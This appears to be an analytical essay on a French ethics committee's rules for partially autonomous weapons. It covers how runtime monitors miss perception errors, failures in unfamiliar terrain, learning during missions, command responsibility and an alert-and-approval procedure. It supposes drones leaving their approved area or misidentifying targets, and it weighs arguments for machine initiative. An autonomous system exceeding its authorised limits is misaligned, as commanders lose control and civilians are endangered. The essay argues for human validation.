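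Human soldiers don't always resolve a dilemma the same way either, because their decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings. The committee gives the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, go further, arguing that only human reasoning can assess proportionality and the risk to bystanders. They offer no data for this, and a machine might well estimate some parts, such as the blast radius, better than a tired officer. A weaker claim is enough to support their practical conclusion that a person has to make the judgement and answer for it. If nobody can specify the correct answer in advance, engineers cannot build a monitor to check for it.

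They also want every anomaly in a system's logic, sensing or behaviour to produce a signal that a person can recognise in time to respond. The difference between limits and standards matters most here. Suppose the framework forbids any attack expected to harm more than two civilians, and the target is the radar on a building that civilians also use, which nobody put on the list of protected sites. Twelve people are asleep inside, but the drone's camera cannot see them, so the software estimates that the attack will harm no civilians. The monitor passes the attack because that estimate is within the limit.

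Nothing in this sequence would trigger an alert. The drone has departed from doctrine, and arguably from its framework, but the monitor can only test the estimate, which is wrong. G7 offers no protection here because it relies on the chain of command receiving an alert. A navigation error is easier to catch because a second instrument or a ground tracking station can contradict the first instrument. For interpreting images, there is often no simple alternative to a neural network to provide a second reading.

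Engineers can build monitors that look for signs of a bad estimate, but these are much less dependable than a check on coordinates. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three such monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), using software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first was rule-based and checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were right for a landing. The second rejected pictures whose brightness, colour or detail was unusual compared with the training pictures. The third looked for activity inside the neural network that differed from its activity when it answered correctly. They note that a rule-based monitor has the advantage that engineers can verify and certify it.

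The runway software was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. Together the three monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all the images. Their catch rate was only slightly better than chance, because they rejected 41% of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The software was still wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors.

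These monitors were deliberately simple and the standard for a correct answer was strict, so better designs should improve on these results. But the rule-based monitor applied its rule exactly and still caught less than a quarter of the errors, while needlessly rejecting 16% of the images. A limit written into a framework can therefore be easy to check but a poor guide to whether the machine is making a mistake.

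### Failure outside the training conditions

Older weapons such as Aegis and Patriot run on explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to an action. Engineers train newer recognition software on examples instead of writing its decision rules. In a 2026 paper, the US policy group ARI argues that such software can give confident wrong answers in an unfamiliar environment, and that neither the operator nor the software can reliably spot them in time. For instance, a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different.

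Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much recognition accuracy can drop in new landscapes. SAR, or synthetic aperture radar, produces images of the ground at night and through cloud. Shaya trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in two simple landscapes, then tested it in three cluttered ones. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles correctly in the landscapes it had trained on and 22.8% in the new ones, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

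To find out why, Shaya blacked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It still gave the right answer 75.6% of the time in the familiar landscapes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new ones. When Shaya blacked out the background instead, accuracy in the new landscapes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. So the original network had partly learned which background went with which vehicle, which misled it in new landscapes but would not have been noticed in a test in the original ones.

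Another of Shaya's experiments more closely resembles the launcher example. The network's training images showed all 40 types from a shallow angle, but only 30 of them from a steep angle. When Shaya tested it on steep-angle images of the remaining ten types, it identified only 9% correctly and labelled nearly 90% as one of the other 30. It was right 69% of the time on those 30 types, so a user might reasonably have believed it could cope with steep angles.

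The drone has the same weakness if its engineers trained it only on radars. Suppose it finds a rocket launcher inside the box, and its software can only label objects as types of radar. The software labels the launcher a radar, the monitor finds "radar" on the list of approved targets, and the drone attacks a type of target that its commander never approved. The commander receives no alert, and the drone's log records a successful attack on a radar.

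Shaya calls such errors confident, but the paper reports no confidence scores, and its networks had to pick one of the 40 names. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a confidence check would have missed the errors. Such checks sometimes work. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes software that gives no answer when its confidence is too low. On 311 pictures from a new source, the share of minivans it declined to name rose from 2.4% to 25%, while wrong names accounted for very little of the loss in performance. A weapon's software ought to fail in the same way, by giving no answer instead of a wrong one, but the minivans in this test were not disguised.

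Failing to detect something is harder to notice than naming it wrongly, because software that misses a person gives the same output as it would if nobody were there. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, compared several versions of software that finds drones in heat images. Even the best version missed more than 40% of the drones, and it did worse when they were very small, flew in front of buildings or were about as warm as the background. The figure may be quite different for people, but a monitor would have the same difficulty noticing the misses.

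Designers can turn some of this risk into limits that a machine can check. An aircraft can measure the angle from which it is taking an image, and its designers know which angles they used in training for each type of target. Shaya suggests calculating the gap between the two and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. A commander could likewise confine the drone to the kinds of terrain on which engineers have tested it. These checks identify answers that nobody has good reason to trust, though an answer that passes them may still be wrong.

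### Learning during a mission

A machine could adapt to unfamiliar conditions by learning from them during a mission. The committee warns in paragraph 87 that, without proper control over what it learns, such a weapon could behave in unexpected and unwanted ways outside its intended framework. In paragraph 88 it adds that a gap could open between what the weapon can do, what the chain of command intends to do with it and what the troops have trained for. Engineers would also find it hard to track which version of the software was in use and how reliable it was.

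The committee still doesn't prohibit learning. In paragraph 118, it accepts that machine learning may allow a partially autonomous weapon to change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission, and says that the chain of command prevails in this case too. In paragraph 119, it says that learning should be kept off-line so that people retain control over the data and over changes to the system. But in the next guideline, G9, it asks only that someone clearly specify the conditions under which a weapon may learn continuously during a mission to compute new tasks.

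This is less restrictive than it first appears, and it is hard to reconcile with the ban on fully autonomous weapons. The summary of the opinion describes those as weapons that can change their rules of operation and are therefore likely to depart from their framework. Read literally, that includes the learning weapons of paragraph 118. The full definition avoids the conflict by adding that the changes must go *beyond* the framework. This distinction can be thin, because a drone that relearns what a radar looks like attacks a larger set of things while its framework stays the same.

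Experiments show why commanders might want learning and why the committee is nervous about it. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tested a classifier on streams of a million images while distortions such as fog and frost kept changing. The classifier was right 17% of the time without learning and 44% of the time with learning and a way of undoing it.

The software had no correct answers to learn from, so it adjusted itself to make its own answers more certain. Over a long stream of images, this can lead a classifier to assign high confidence to a few wrong answers. Mishra's program therefore restored the original version whenever it detected a sudden jump in uncertainty. Earlier methods without such resets collapsed. Mishra warns that this signal may fail if someone tampers with the images, which an enemy would have every reason to do, for example by setting out decoys for the drone to learn from.

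Other results are more encouraging. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse over 256 batches of distorted images. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), controllers that had adapted to increasingly severe changes in conditions showed no observable loss of skill when they returned to flat, undisturbed ground. But Mishra notes that methods that seem stable over 10,000 steps often fail over a million. A drone handling ten images a second would process 72,000 in two hours, which is between those two figures, so these studies don't show whether its adaptation would fail within a single mission.

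What the machine learns matters at least as much as how long it learns for. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of robotics, finds that researchers generally avoid unrestricted relearning in the field. One system, Neural Fly, does most of its learning beforehand and updates only a few coefficients in flight. A monitor can still keep a drone within its permitted limits when the drone adjusts a few numbers to cope with a crosswind, but if the drone changes how it recognizes radars, the monitor can no longer rely on the meaning of "radar" in the rules it checks.

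A rule against changing the software's parameters would also not cover every kind of adaptation. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), some robots can specialise on the spot from instructions or a few examples, without changing the underlying model. The conditions that G9 calls for should therefore cover changes in behaviour, however the machine produces them.

The case for the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons is that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at combatants and away from civilians, as the laws of war require. The French committee summarises the Red Cross's concerns that machine learning can introduce bias and make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, and that people with a smaller role lose attention and struggle to take back control. The committee still does not rule out letting weapons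 adapt during a mission, because each side in combat responds to the other. For example, an enemy that changes its decoys could defeat drones that have to wait a week for a software update.

The two approaches would also classify weapons differently. Suppose a drone has one fixed rule that extends its box by 3 km whenever it detects a launcher. It is quite predictable, but the French definition makes it fully autonomous because it can go beyond its framework. Another drone might be unable to change anything but have recognition software that fails in unfamiliar terrain. The French would class it as partially autonomous and could accept it, whereas the Red Cross would have grounds to ban it.

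For the people on the ground, predictability is the better test, since it concerns what the weapon will hit. But it is harder to apply, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and a ban would have to specify how much unpredictability is too much. The French test is easier to enforce, but keeping all learning off-line would address only most of the committee's worries about changing software, and would not address the Red Cross's concern. Shaya's network learned nothing during its tests, yet its accuracy fell from 97% to 23%.

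## When departing from doctrine is initiative and when it is a fault

Suppose a human pilot flies the drone's mission, with the same limits on targets, area and hours. At 03:00 the pilot sees the launcher, cannot reach headquarters by radio, and destroys the launcher. The pilot's superiors might award a medal or open a disciplinary inquiry. They would first have to establish which rule the pilot departed from, because officers may set aside some rules but not others.

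### Four kinds of departure

| Departure from | Example | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Doctrine favours destroying air-defence radars early, but a commander spares one for two days because its signals give away the enemy's missile batteries | The commander in charge of the operation |
| Employment framework | The drone attacks the launcher 3 km outside its box | The chain of command, by validating a new framework first |
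| Rules of engagement | The launcher stands 2 km from a neutral country, and the rules forbid attacks within 5 km of the border | The authority that issued the rules, or an officer to whom it has given that power |
| Law of war | The crew has parked beside a crowded shelter, and an attack would kill far more civilians than the military advantage could justify | Nobody |

Departing from doctrine needs the least permission. *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023) quotes a definition of doctrine as "institutionalized beliefs about what works in war", and what usually works can fail in a particular case. The commander who spares the radar has judged that following doctrine would be wrong in this case.

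A framework is closer to an order. The drone cannot move the box an officer has set for it, though that officer can, within the rules of engagement and the uses engineers have qualified the weapon for. A changed weapon may also need a new legal review.

Rules of engagement often come from far above the officer who applies them, and in a coalition each country has its own. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI tool has recommended. The officer asks the lawyer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" A strike can comply fully with the ally's rules and still depart from Australia's. The article therefore suggests that the lawyer check the Australian rules separately each time, whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

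Nobody can authorise a breach of the law of war. French rules of discipline, as the Defence Ethics Committee summarises them, forbid superiors to give unlawful orders and subordinates to carry them out. Urgency does not excuse a breach, but it can affect what is lawful. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a launcher that is about to kill thirty soldiers brings a greater advantage than destroying the same launcher in a repair yard, so a risk to two bystanders might be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second.

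An attack can also stay within the framework and still be unlawful. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack by ten autonomous drones on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about 2024. They killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The drones' maker said that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A drone with such a broad framework could hardly depart from it. If a farmer walked into the field, the drone would kill the farmer while following its orders, and a court would have to ask what the people who chose the field had done to make sure no civilians were there.

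Soldiers must disobey a plainly unlawful order. A partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) has no such duty, and it couldn't disobey anyway, because guideline G6 requires that it never be able to leave its framework on its own. If an officer draws the box around a village and lists every vehicle in it as a target, a human pilot must refuse to fly the mission. A drone will take off, so the people who write and check its framework must be the ones to refuse.

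### Mission command and subsidiarity

Western armies teach officers to expect plans to fail. Under *mission command*, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross the river. The captain finds that the bridge has been destroyed, but discovers an unguarded ford 2 km upstream. Seizing the ford departs from the wording of the order but serves its purpose, and a captain who stayed at the destroyed bridge instead would have failed.

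The US Army's 2019 manual on mission command calls this "disciplined initiative" and treats it as a duty that subordinates carry out within the limits of their commander's intent. The French term is *subsidiarity*, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to take it. France's concept for employing its forces lists nine factors that give an army the upper hand. The first is the performance of command, which the committee's summary calls "the driving force underpinned by the principle of subsidiarity". The French rules of discipline demand obedience to orders but also give the mission primacy "until success is achieved or all means of action are exhausted".

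Policies on military AI also use the word "judgement", but they mean human judgement. The Cove quotes the US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

Mission command gives subordinates much more freedom to choose a method than to exceed the limits they are given. Those limits often exist for reasons the subordinate cannot see. If the brigade had put the ford off limits because friendly artillery was about to shell it, crossing there would be a fault, even if the captain thought it served the purpose of the mission.

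By these standards, the pilot with the dead radio probably showed initiative. Commanders had not foreseen the launcher, the pilot could not ask them about it, the rules of engagement allowed attacks on launchers, and protecting friendly troops was part of the operation's purpose. The pilot still took a risk, because commanders sometimes draw a box to keep aircraft clear of friendly fire. If the radio had worked and the pilot had had ten minutes to spare, attacking without asking would have been a fault, even if it had saved the same soldiers, because the decision would have belonged to a superior.

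In paragraph 116, the committee says that subsidiarity still applies when forces use PALWS, though it expects some tension because higher levels will want more control over such complex weapons. The committee's definitions suggest that subsidiarity gives no licence to the drone itself, even though the drone is at the lowest level. Under those definitions, a commander delegates authority to a lower commander, whereas a weapon only receives tasks to compute and execute. Subsidiarity therefore determines which officer controls the drone. It might be a captain near the threatened troops instead of a general in the capital, which could save several minutes.

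### The argument from human initiative

If the pilot may attack the launcher, perhaps the drone may too. The argument for this needs three premises:

1. Officers may depart from doctrine when the situation demands it.
2. A machine may read the situation faster than an officer, and at least as accurately.
3. A quick and accurate reading of the situation is what entitles an officer to depart.

If all three are true, a machine that reads the situation well enough may also depart.

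The first premise is true of doctrine, but it is the framework that stops the drone from attacking the launcher. The attack would be consistent with doctrine. To cover that case, the premise would have to be that officers who cannot reach a superior may exceed their orders to serve the purpose of those orders, within the rules of engagement and the law. This is still plausible, and it covers the pilot with the dead radio, but not a drone with a working link and a superior who can answer in time.

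The US Air Force's planning trials strongly support the second premise on speed. Accuracy is more doubtful, especially when orders no longer fit the situation, because the planners usually did not foresee it and the engineers probably did not test for it either. Shaya's vehicle-recognition network did far worse when the landscape changed. People also do worse in unfamiliar surroundings, but Shaya did not show human analysts the same images, which a fair comparison would require.

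Machines running the same software are also more likely than people to make the same mistake. Suppose a hundred lieutenants each come across a farm vehicle that looks like a launcher, and one in a hundred would mistake it for a launcher. Their army should expect about one wrong attack. If a hundred drones share software that makes this mistake, there may be a hundred wrong attacks in one night. This could happen even if the drones had a lower error rate than the lieutenants over a whole year.

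Critics of the third premise say that an officer also understands the purpose of the orders. The pilot may know from the evening briefing that the radar strike must open a path for other aircraft at 04:00, and that no other weapon can do it. Diverting to the launcher would save the troops but might lose the other aircraft.

Defenders of machine initiative can answer that officers often know no more than their orders say, and that a commander could give the software a list of purposes and priorities. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the wider claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) argues that the legal standard should be the "best application possible", whether a person or a machine achieves it. On this view,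 a drone that reliably picks the target its commander would have picked does not have to understand the reasons for that choice.

It is hard to show that a drone is reliable in this sense. Engineers need test cases with known right answers. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, doubts that such answers can exist for principles like proportionality, whose terms may be deliberately vague to leave room for context. Engineers could instead compare the drone's choices with those of experienced commanders in thousands of scenarios. If the commanders agreed with one another 80% of the time, and the drone agreed with them about as often, the objection would lose most of its force for situations like those in the test, so better machines might overcome it.

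Better machines would not remove the objection about responsibility. A pilot has to explain an attack afterwards and, unlike a drone, may lose a career or go to prison over it. Knowing this gives the pilot a reason to hold fire when in doubt, and the explanation helps superiors decide how far to trust that pilot next time.

The argument from human initiative supports giving machines wider instructions in some cases, but not giving them an officer's freedom to exceed their instructions. The usual reply is that the officer who launched the drone can answer for what it does. That is true if the officer knew roughly which departures to expect, such as attacks on launchers up to 3 km outside the box, but then the officer has approved those attacks in advance and the drone is not showing initiative. An officer who had no way of knowing would have to answer for a choice that nobody made or foresaw.

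The argument is much stronger when the machine departs from doctrine by doing less. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was leading a patrol in Afghanistan when a young girl came to scout its position for the Taliban. The law of war arguably allowed the Rangers to shoot her because she was helping the enemy find them, but they did not. In a New York Times article that Pulse republished, Scharre fears that a robot would have killed her, and asks how anyone could teach it the difference between "what is legal and what is right".

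A machine does not have to answer this question completely to be allowed to hold fire. If the drone declines an attack that its framework permits, a commander who disagrees can often order the attack a minute later, whereas nobody can undo an attack that the framework forbids. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, as it would among the troops in front of the launcher, but it requires less trust in the drone's judgement, at least when a commander is available to correct it.

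### Ramos's firefight as a test of human judgement

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, the Rangers had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire.

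They fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a panicked radio call and then immediately telling the commander who had made the decision and who was responsible for it.

Ramos uses this experience to argue that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because machines compute and do not judge. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier works out which from the context. Ramos may be right, but the firefight is odd evidence for this argument, because an experienced leader with elite troops, radios and air support made the wrong decision. No machine faced the same decision, so the case cannot show whether one would have done better.

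Ramos also says that the problem with machines is a lack of judgement, which more data will not solve. But in the firefight, the judgement looks reasonable and the data were bad. Three sources agreed, which most people would take as strong confirmation. If the sources were independent and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand. But a sniper who has just heard that the enemy is closing in is more likely to take any movement for the enemy. If the second and third sources repeat the first one's mistake, the chance that all three are wrong is 10%. Ramos does not say how the snipers came to their view, so this is only a possible explanation.

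Ramos says that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but the reports Ramos lists did not contradict one another. The software would have needed more information, such as the positions of every friendly soldier on the ridge. With only the same three reports, an autonomous weapon would probably also have fired, and sooner.

Nothing in the account suggests that Ramos departed from doctrine, the rules of engagement or the law. A platoon leader had the authority to order fire and acted on reports from trained observers. The argument from human initiative depends on people being good at knowing when to break a rule, and this case provides little evidence about that. It does show that a bad result does not prove a fault, just as the launcher's destruction would not prove that the pilot had been right to attack it.

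The account is more useful on responsibility. The commander could almost immediately question someone who knew what the observers had reported and why the platoon had fired. An autonomous weapon could record its inputs in more detail, but it could not accept blame. A commander who had launched one could have made the same radio call as Ramos, taking responsibility without having chosen the target, but would have known much less about why the weapon had fired.

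Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered surroundings, such as the open ocean, high altitude or structured airspace. This fits the evidence on image recognition. A launcher alone on a plain is much closer to those conditions than one in a village street.

### Paragraph 55 and the line between PALWS and LAWS

The Defence Ethics Committee comes close to allowing machine initiative in paragraph 55. After describing fully autonomous weapons (LAWS), it says it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which "overriding the specifications could create an operational advantage" and so be acceptable to military command. Yet in its third principle, the Committee calls French use of LAWS "absolutely contrary" to the constitution. It is hard to see how something absolutely contrary to the constitution could be acceptable, even in exceptional cases.

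The conflict disappears if an officer in command lifts the drone's limits and sets new ones, which G7 already allows. But the admission directly follows a sentence about software that changes its own rules, so the committee probably meant an override by the machine.

The next sentence suggests another explanation, because in it the committee concludes that the dividing line must "therefore" rest on technical or organisational safeguards. The committee seems to regard the advantage as a temptation. A commander whose troops are about to die will want a drone that can break its limits, so the people who build and regulate drones have to make sure in advance that it cannot. On this more charitable reading, the admission is a reason for drawing a firm line, though the committee also concedes that the line has a drawback.

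The word "organisational" causes the trouble. Suppose the makers give the drone software that lets it leave its box, and regulations forbid anyone to switch the software on without a general's signature. This organisational safeguard would seem to satisfy paragraph 55, but the drone would violate G6, which forbids it to have the capacity at all.

The drone is still a PALWS if the general uses the switch to replace one set of limits with another, for example by allowing attacks on launchers within 3 km of the box until 04:00. If the switch allows attacks on whatever target the software rates highest, the drone becomes a LAWS even with the general's signature, because no limits remain.

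Paragraph 55 therefore weakens the committee's claim that the two classes differ in nature, though a distinction remains. The two drones could share all their hardware and nearly all their software, and differ in one setting. In paragraph 120 the committee adds that some of a weapon's functions are more critical than others, and that studying them one by one could reveal acceptable departures from its principles. Few people would object if a drone left its planned altitude to dodge a missile. The committee would need to say which departures it has in mind for choosing targets, but it gives no example.

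### Who answers when a machine departs

Suppose a software fault lets the drone leave its box, and it destroys a bus that it has classified as a launcher. The drone cannot be held responsible, so investigators have to determine which people are. According to the committee, they would ask who decided to use the system in these surroundings, whether those people knew it could make such an error, whether the deployment complied with doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risk. Because these questions are hard to answer afterwards, the committee wants the forces to map everyone's responsibilities beforehand, though without predicting what a court would decide.

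Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, adds that commanders have to seek out reasonably available information, and that this duty applies at every level of command up to the civilian leadership.

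Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes this duty as a model for controlling autonomous weapons. Commanders control the operation as a whole, though not each pull of a trigger, through rules of engagement, limits on time and area, lists of protected places and higher approval for risky attacks. On this view, a weapon is under meaningful human control if its commanders understand what it can and cannot do, can limit at least where and when it operates, and can investigate why it did something unexpected.

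But Article 28 presupposes a crime by someone under the commander's control. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and legally the drone has neither. If nobody meant to attack a bus, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, has noted that some people want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps of this kind, since the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

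Miller replies that the duties to train forces, investigate possible violations and remedy them allow accountability even for an unforeseen action, but this is only a partial answer. A commander whose drone leaves its box for the first time, after thorough testing, may have done nothing wrong. If the drones also left their boxes on the two previous nights and the commander never read the logs showing this, the commander has clearly failed in a duty and deserves at least military discipline. Whether a court could convict the commander of a war crime is less certain. The state can owe compensation for a violation in either case, but paying it does not establish who made a bad decision.

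Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians and requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. It also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but, as Miller notes, supports many of its provisions.

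The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply to a machine. Suppose a school bus stops beside a radar when the drone is eight seconds into its dive. The drone's camera records the bus, but nobody at headquarters is watching, so nothing has become apparent to any person. A human pilot would still have had to pull away. The best way to respect the duty to call off the attack is to program the drone to abort when it detects such a vehicle.

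G5 lets only the chain of command cancel a mission in progress, but the drone can break off one attack and still continue the mission. The commander can write the condition for breaking off into the framework, so the drone would be following its framework when it turned away. If the bus was there and the drone's software failed to recognise it, investigators would ask whether the commander and the engineers had known how often the software missed buses.

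### Whether the law requires human judgement in each attack

Jensen maintains that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, so a machine may do it if it can check targets and weigh harm at least as well as a person. In 2019 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, similarly saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and treated human control as a means of complying with the law. The Red Cross disagrees, holding that the rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements about the particular context.

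Jensen's case rested partly on the absence of any agreement among states in 2020, and that part is now dated. The UN expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes. But Turkey stated for the record that this wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, another UN transcript shows. In November, states agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

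Most governments now seem to accept that the law requires some human judgement, but they have not agreed that a person must judge each attack. In a monograph on US policy, Deveraux (2026) suggests a middle course, in which the Pentagon should focus less on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement process, including decisions before launch.

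This approach suits a drone that stays in its box. Jensen points out that "those who plan or decide" includes the officers who order autonomous weapons into battle. An officer who sends the drone after radars in one area has decided on attacks of that kind, and can check beforehand which civilians live there. But if the drone leaves the box to attack the launcher on its own, no officer has planned or decided on that attack. If launching a drone able to make the attack counted as deciding on it, the officer would have had to assess the risk to civilians for targets and places that nobody had named, which is impossible. So even if the law doesn't require human judgement in each attack, a machine's departure from its framework is hard to justify, because no earlier human judgement covers it.

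Responsibility can extend to designers when a drone does something its commander had no reason to expect. The committee's second principle makes people responsible for a weapon's design as well as its use, and under guideline G11 a formal chain of responsibility should run from definition and development to use. Punishing an engineer for a war crime would still be difficult, since the engineer may have written the code years earlier with no particular attack in mind. It is more realistic to hold a company or testing authority responsible for hiding a known fault or certifying a drone it had not tested properly.

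International rules may give investigators little help with this. In August 2026 the Red Cross's working paper, ICRC (2026), defended draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final September text mentions neither these qualities nor design and development, and Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. Without a traceable record, investigators may be unable to tell whether the engineers' code or the commander's framework caused the loss of the bus. An earlier draft stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed, but that principle doesn't identify which person is responsible.

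The committee warns against treating people as a last resort who can take over whenever the automated functions "don't know what to do", and insists that people must be capable of exercising the control for which they remain responsible. An operator who receives an alert five seconds before the drone hits the bus cannot exercise that control. The officers who wrote the framework and the engineers who designed the alert had months to prepare for that moment, and they bear far more responsibility than the operator, though investigators may be tempted to blame whoever was nearest to the controls.

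## Alerting command and validating a new framework, step by step

The English and French versions of Guideline G7 differ on when it applies. The English begins "In any urgent operational situation", which suggests that it applies only when the situation is urgent. The French original, by the Comité d'éthique de la défense, begins *Quelle que soit l'urgence*, or "however urgent". Under that wording, officers have to validate a new framework whether or not the situation is urgent. The French version also fits better with G6, under which the weapon can never leave its framework unless the chain of command intervenes.

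The translation also alters paragraph 117, which explains why the committee wanted G7. The English refers to a "tactical advantage" in taking urgent decisions, but the French has *confort tactique* ("tactical comfort"), and this comfort creates the risk of departing from doctrine. A drone that gives a tired officer a ready-made answer provides this kind of comfort. The committee was probably worried about officers relying on the machine as well as about the machine departing from doctrine.

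Neither version specifies who has to raise the alert. It could be the drone, its operator, or the threatened troops, who might see the launcher first and radio headquarters. G7 also doesn't name the officer who has to receive it. The committee leaves it to the command to set the degree of control for each weapon and context, so the operation order is the natural place to name that officer. Otherwise, a duty officer may spend two of the four available minutes finding out who is entitled to answer.

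Because command must validate the framework explicitly, the drone cannot treat silence as consent, infer permission from a general order to protect friendly troops, or act because its software calculates that the commander would probably agree. An officer who presses "approve" without reading the message has still validated the framework explicitly. But the definition of a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) forbids this, because commanders may assign critical tasks to such a weapon only after assessing the situation. The Defence Ethics Committee defines that assessment as reasoning that takes in all the factors influencing the military situation. Nobody can do that fully in four minutes, so a workable standard would cover only the factors that could change the commander's decision.

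G7 also doesn't define "new". The safest reading is that a framework is new if any item in G6 changes (the target, the area, the hours, the constraints or the rules of engagement). On that reading, an attack 50 m outside the permitted area needs validation, just as one 3 km outside does. Holding fire doesn't need validation, because the drone is doing less than its framework permits. Commanders can also set limits that move without making the framework new. For example, if a framework permits the drone to attack radars within 5 km of a friendly convoy, the permitted area moves with the convoy.

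In the French text, the command validates the *use* of a new framework, and the body of the opinion adds that this framework is planned (*prévu*) for the weapon. This suggests that a framework the staff drafted in advance would still need an officer's approval at the time of use.

Under G7, the command "must" validate a new framework, which, read literally, obliges it to approve every one. The committee presumably meant that nobody may use a new framework without approval, which leaves the command free to refuse. A more serious gap is that G7 has no rule for what the drone does while it waits, or what happens if nobody answers.

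### The drone's request, from detection to review

The opinion contains parts of a procedure for the launcher case, and the table adds a reconstruction of the rest. The crew will fire at 03:05, and the drone needs one minute to reach the launcher.

| Step | On the night | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 03:00:00. The planner proposes attacking the launcher. The monitor rejects the plan because the target is outside the box and is not a radar | Reconstruction |
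| Alert | 03:00:10. The drone sends headquarters its evidence, the limits it would need and a deadline of 03:03:30 | G7 requires an alert; its contents are a reconstruction |
| Hold | The drone circles inside the box, near the edge closest to the launcher | G6 keeps it inside; the circling is a reconstruction |
| Answer | 03:03:00. An officer approves, refuses or amends the request | G7 requires explicit validation, and G5 lets only the chain of command change targets; amendment is a reconstruction |
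| Act | 03:03:10. The drone loads the new limits, confirms that the launcher is still there and attacks about a minute later | Reconstruction |
| Expire | 03:05:00. The new limits lapse and the old framework applies again | G6 requires time limits; the automatic return to the old framework is a reconstruction |
| Record and review | The command evaluates the strike and passes on the lessons | G5, G14 and G18 |

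Paragraph 132 gives some guidance on what the alert should contain. People supervising a weapon need enough information to understand how the mission is going and predict the system's goals. Besides asking "Target outside area, approve?", a useful alert would show the picture, the software's confidence and what else the object might be. It would also state what the drone will do if the supervisor approves, refuses or doesn't answer.

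The drone should request the smallest change that would work, such as permission to attack one launcher at stated coordinates until 03:05. If the officer instead approves "rocket launchers within 3 km of the box until 04:00", the drone could attack a second launcher that threatens nobody at 03:40 and still be within its new framework. G7 requires approval of limits, not of each shot, so the wording of those limits determines how much the officer leaves the drone to decide.

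How long the officer has to decide depends on where the drone waits. If it goes back to hunting radars and flies directly away from the launcher, every second of waiting adds a second to the return flight, and the time for approval falls from four minutes to about two. Circling near the edge avoids most of this loss. A full circle takes about 32 s, so the drone may be pointing the wrong way when the answer arrives, and the deadline in the table allows half a minute for this. While it circles, the drone also finds no radars elsewhere in the box, and an enemy gunner may find it easier to hit.

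Between the alert and the deadline, the officer has 200 s. There are at least five things to check:

- whether the picture really shows a launcher
- whether civilians are nearby
- whether friendly aircraft or shells are about to cross the area
- whether the rules of engagement allow the attack
- whether engineers have tested the drone against launchers

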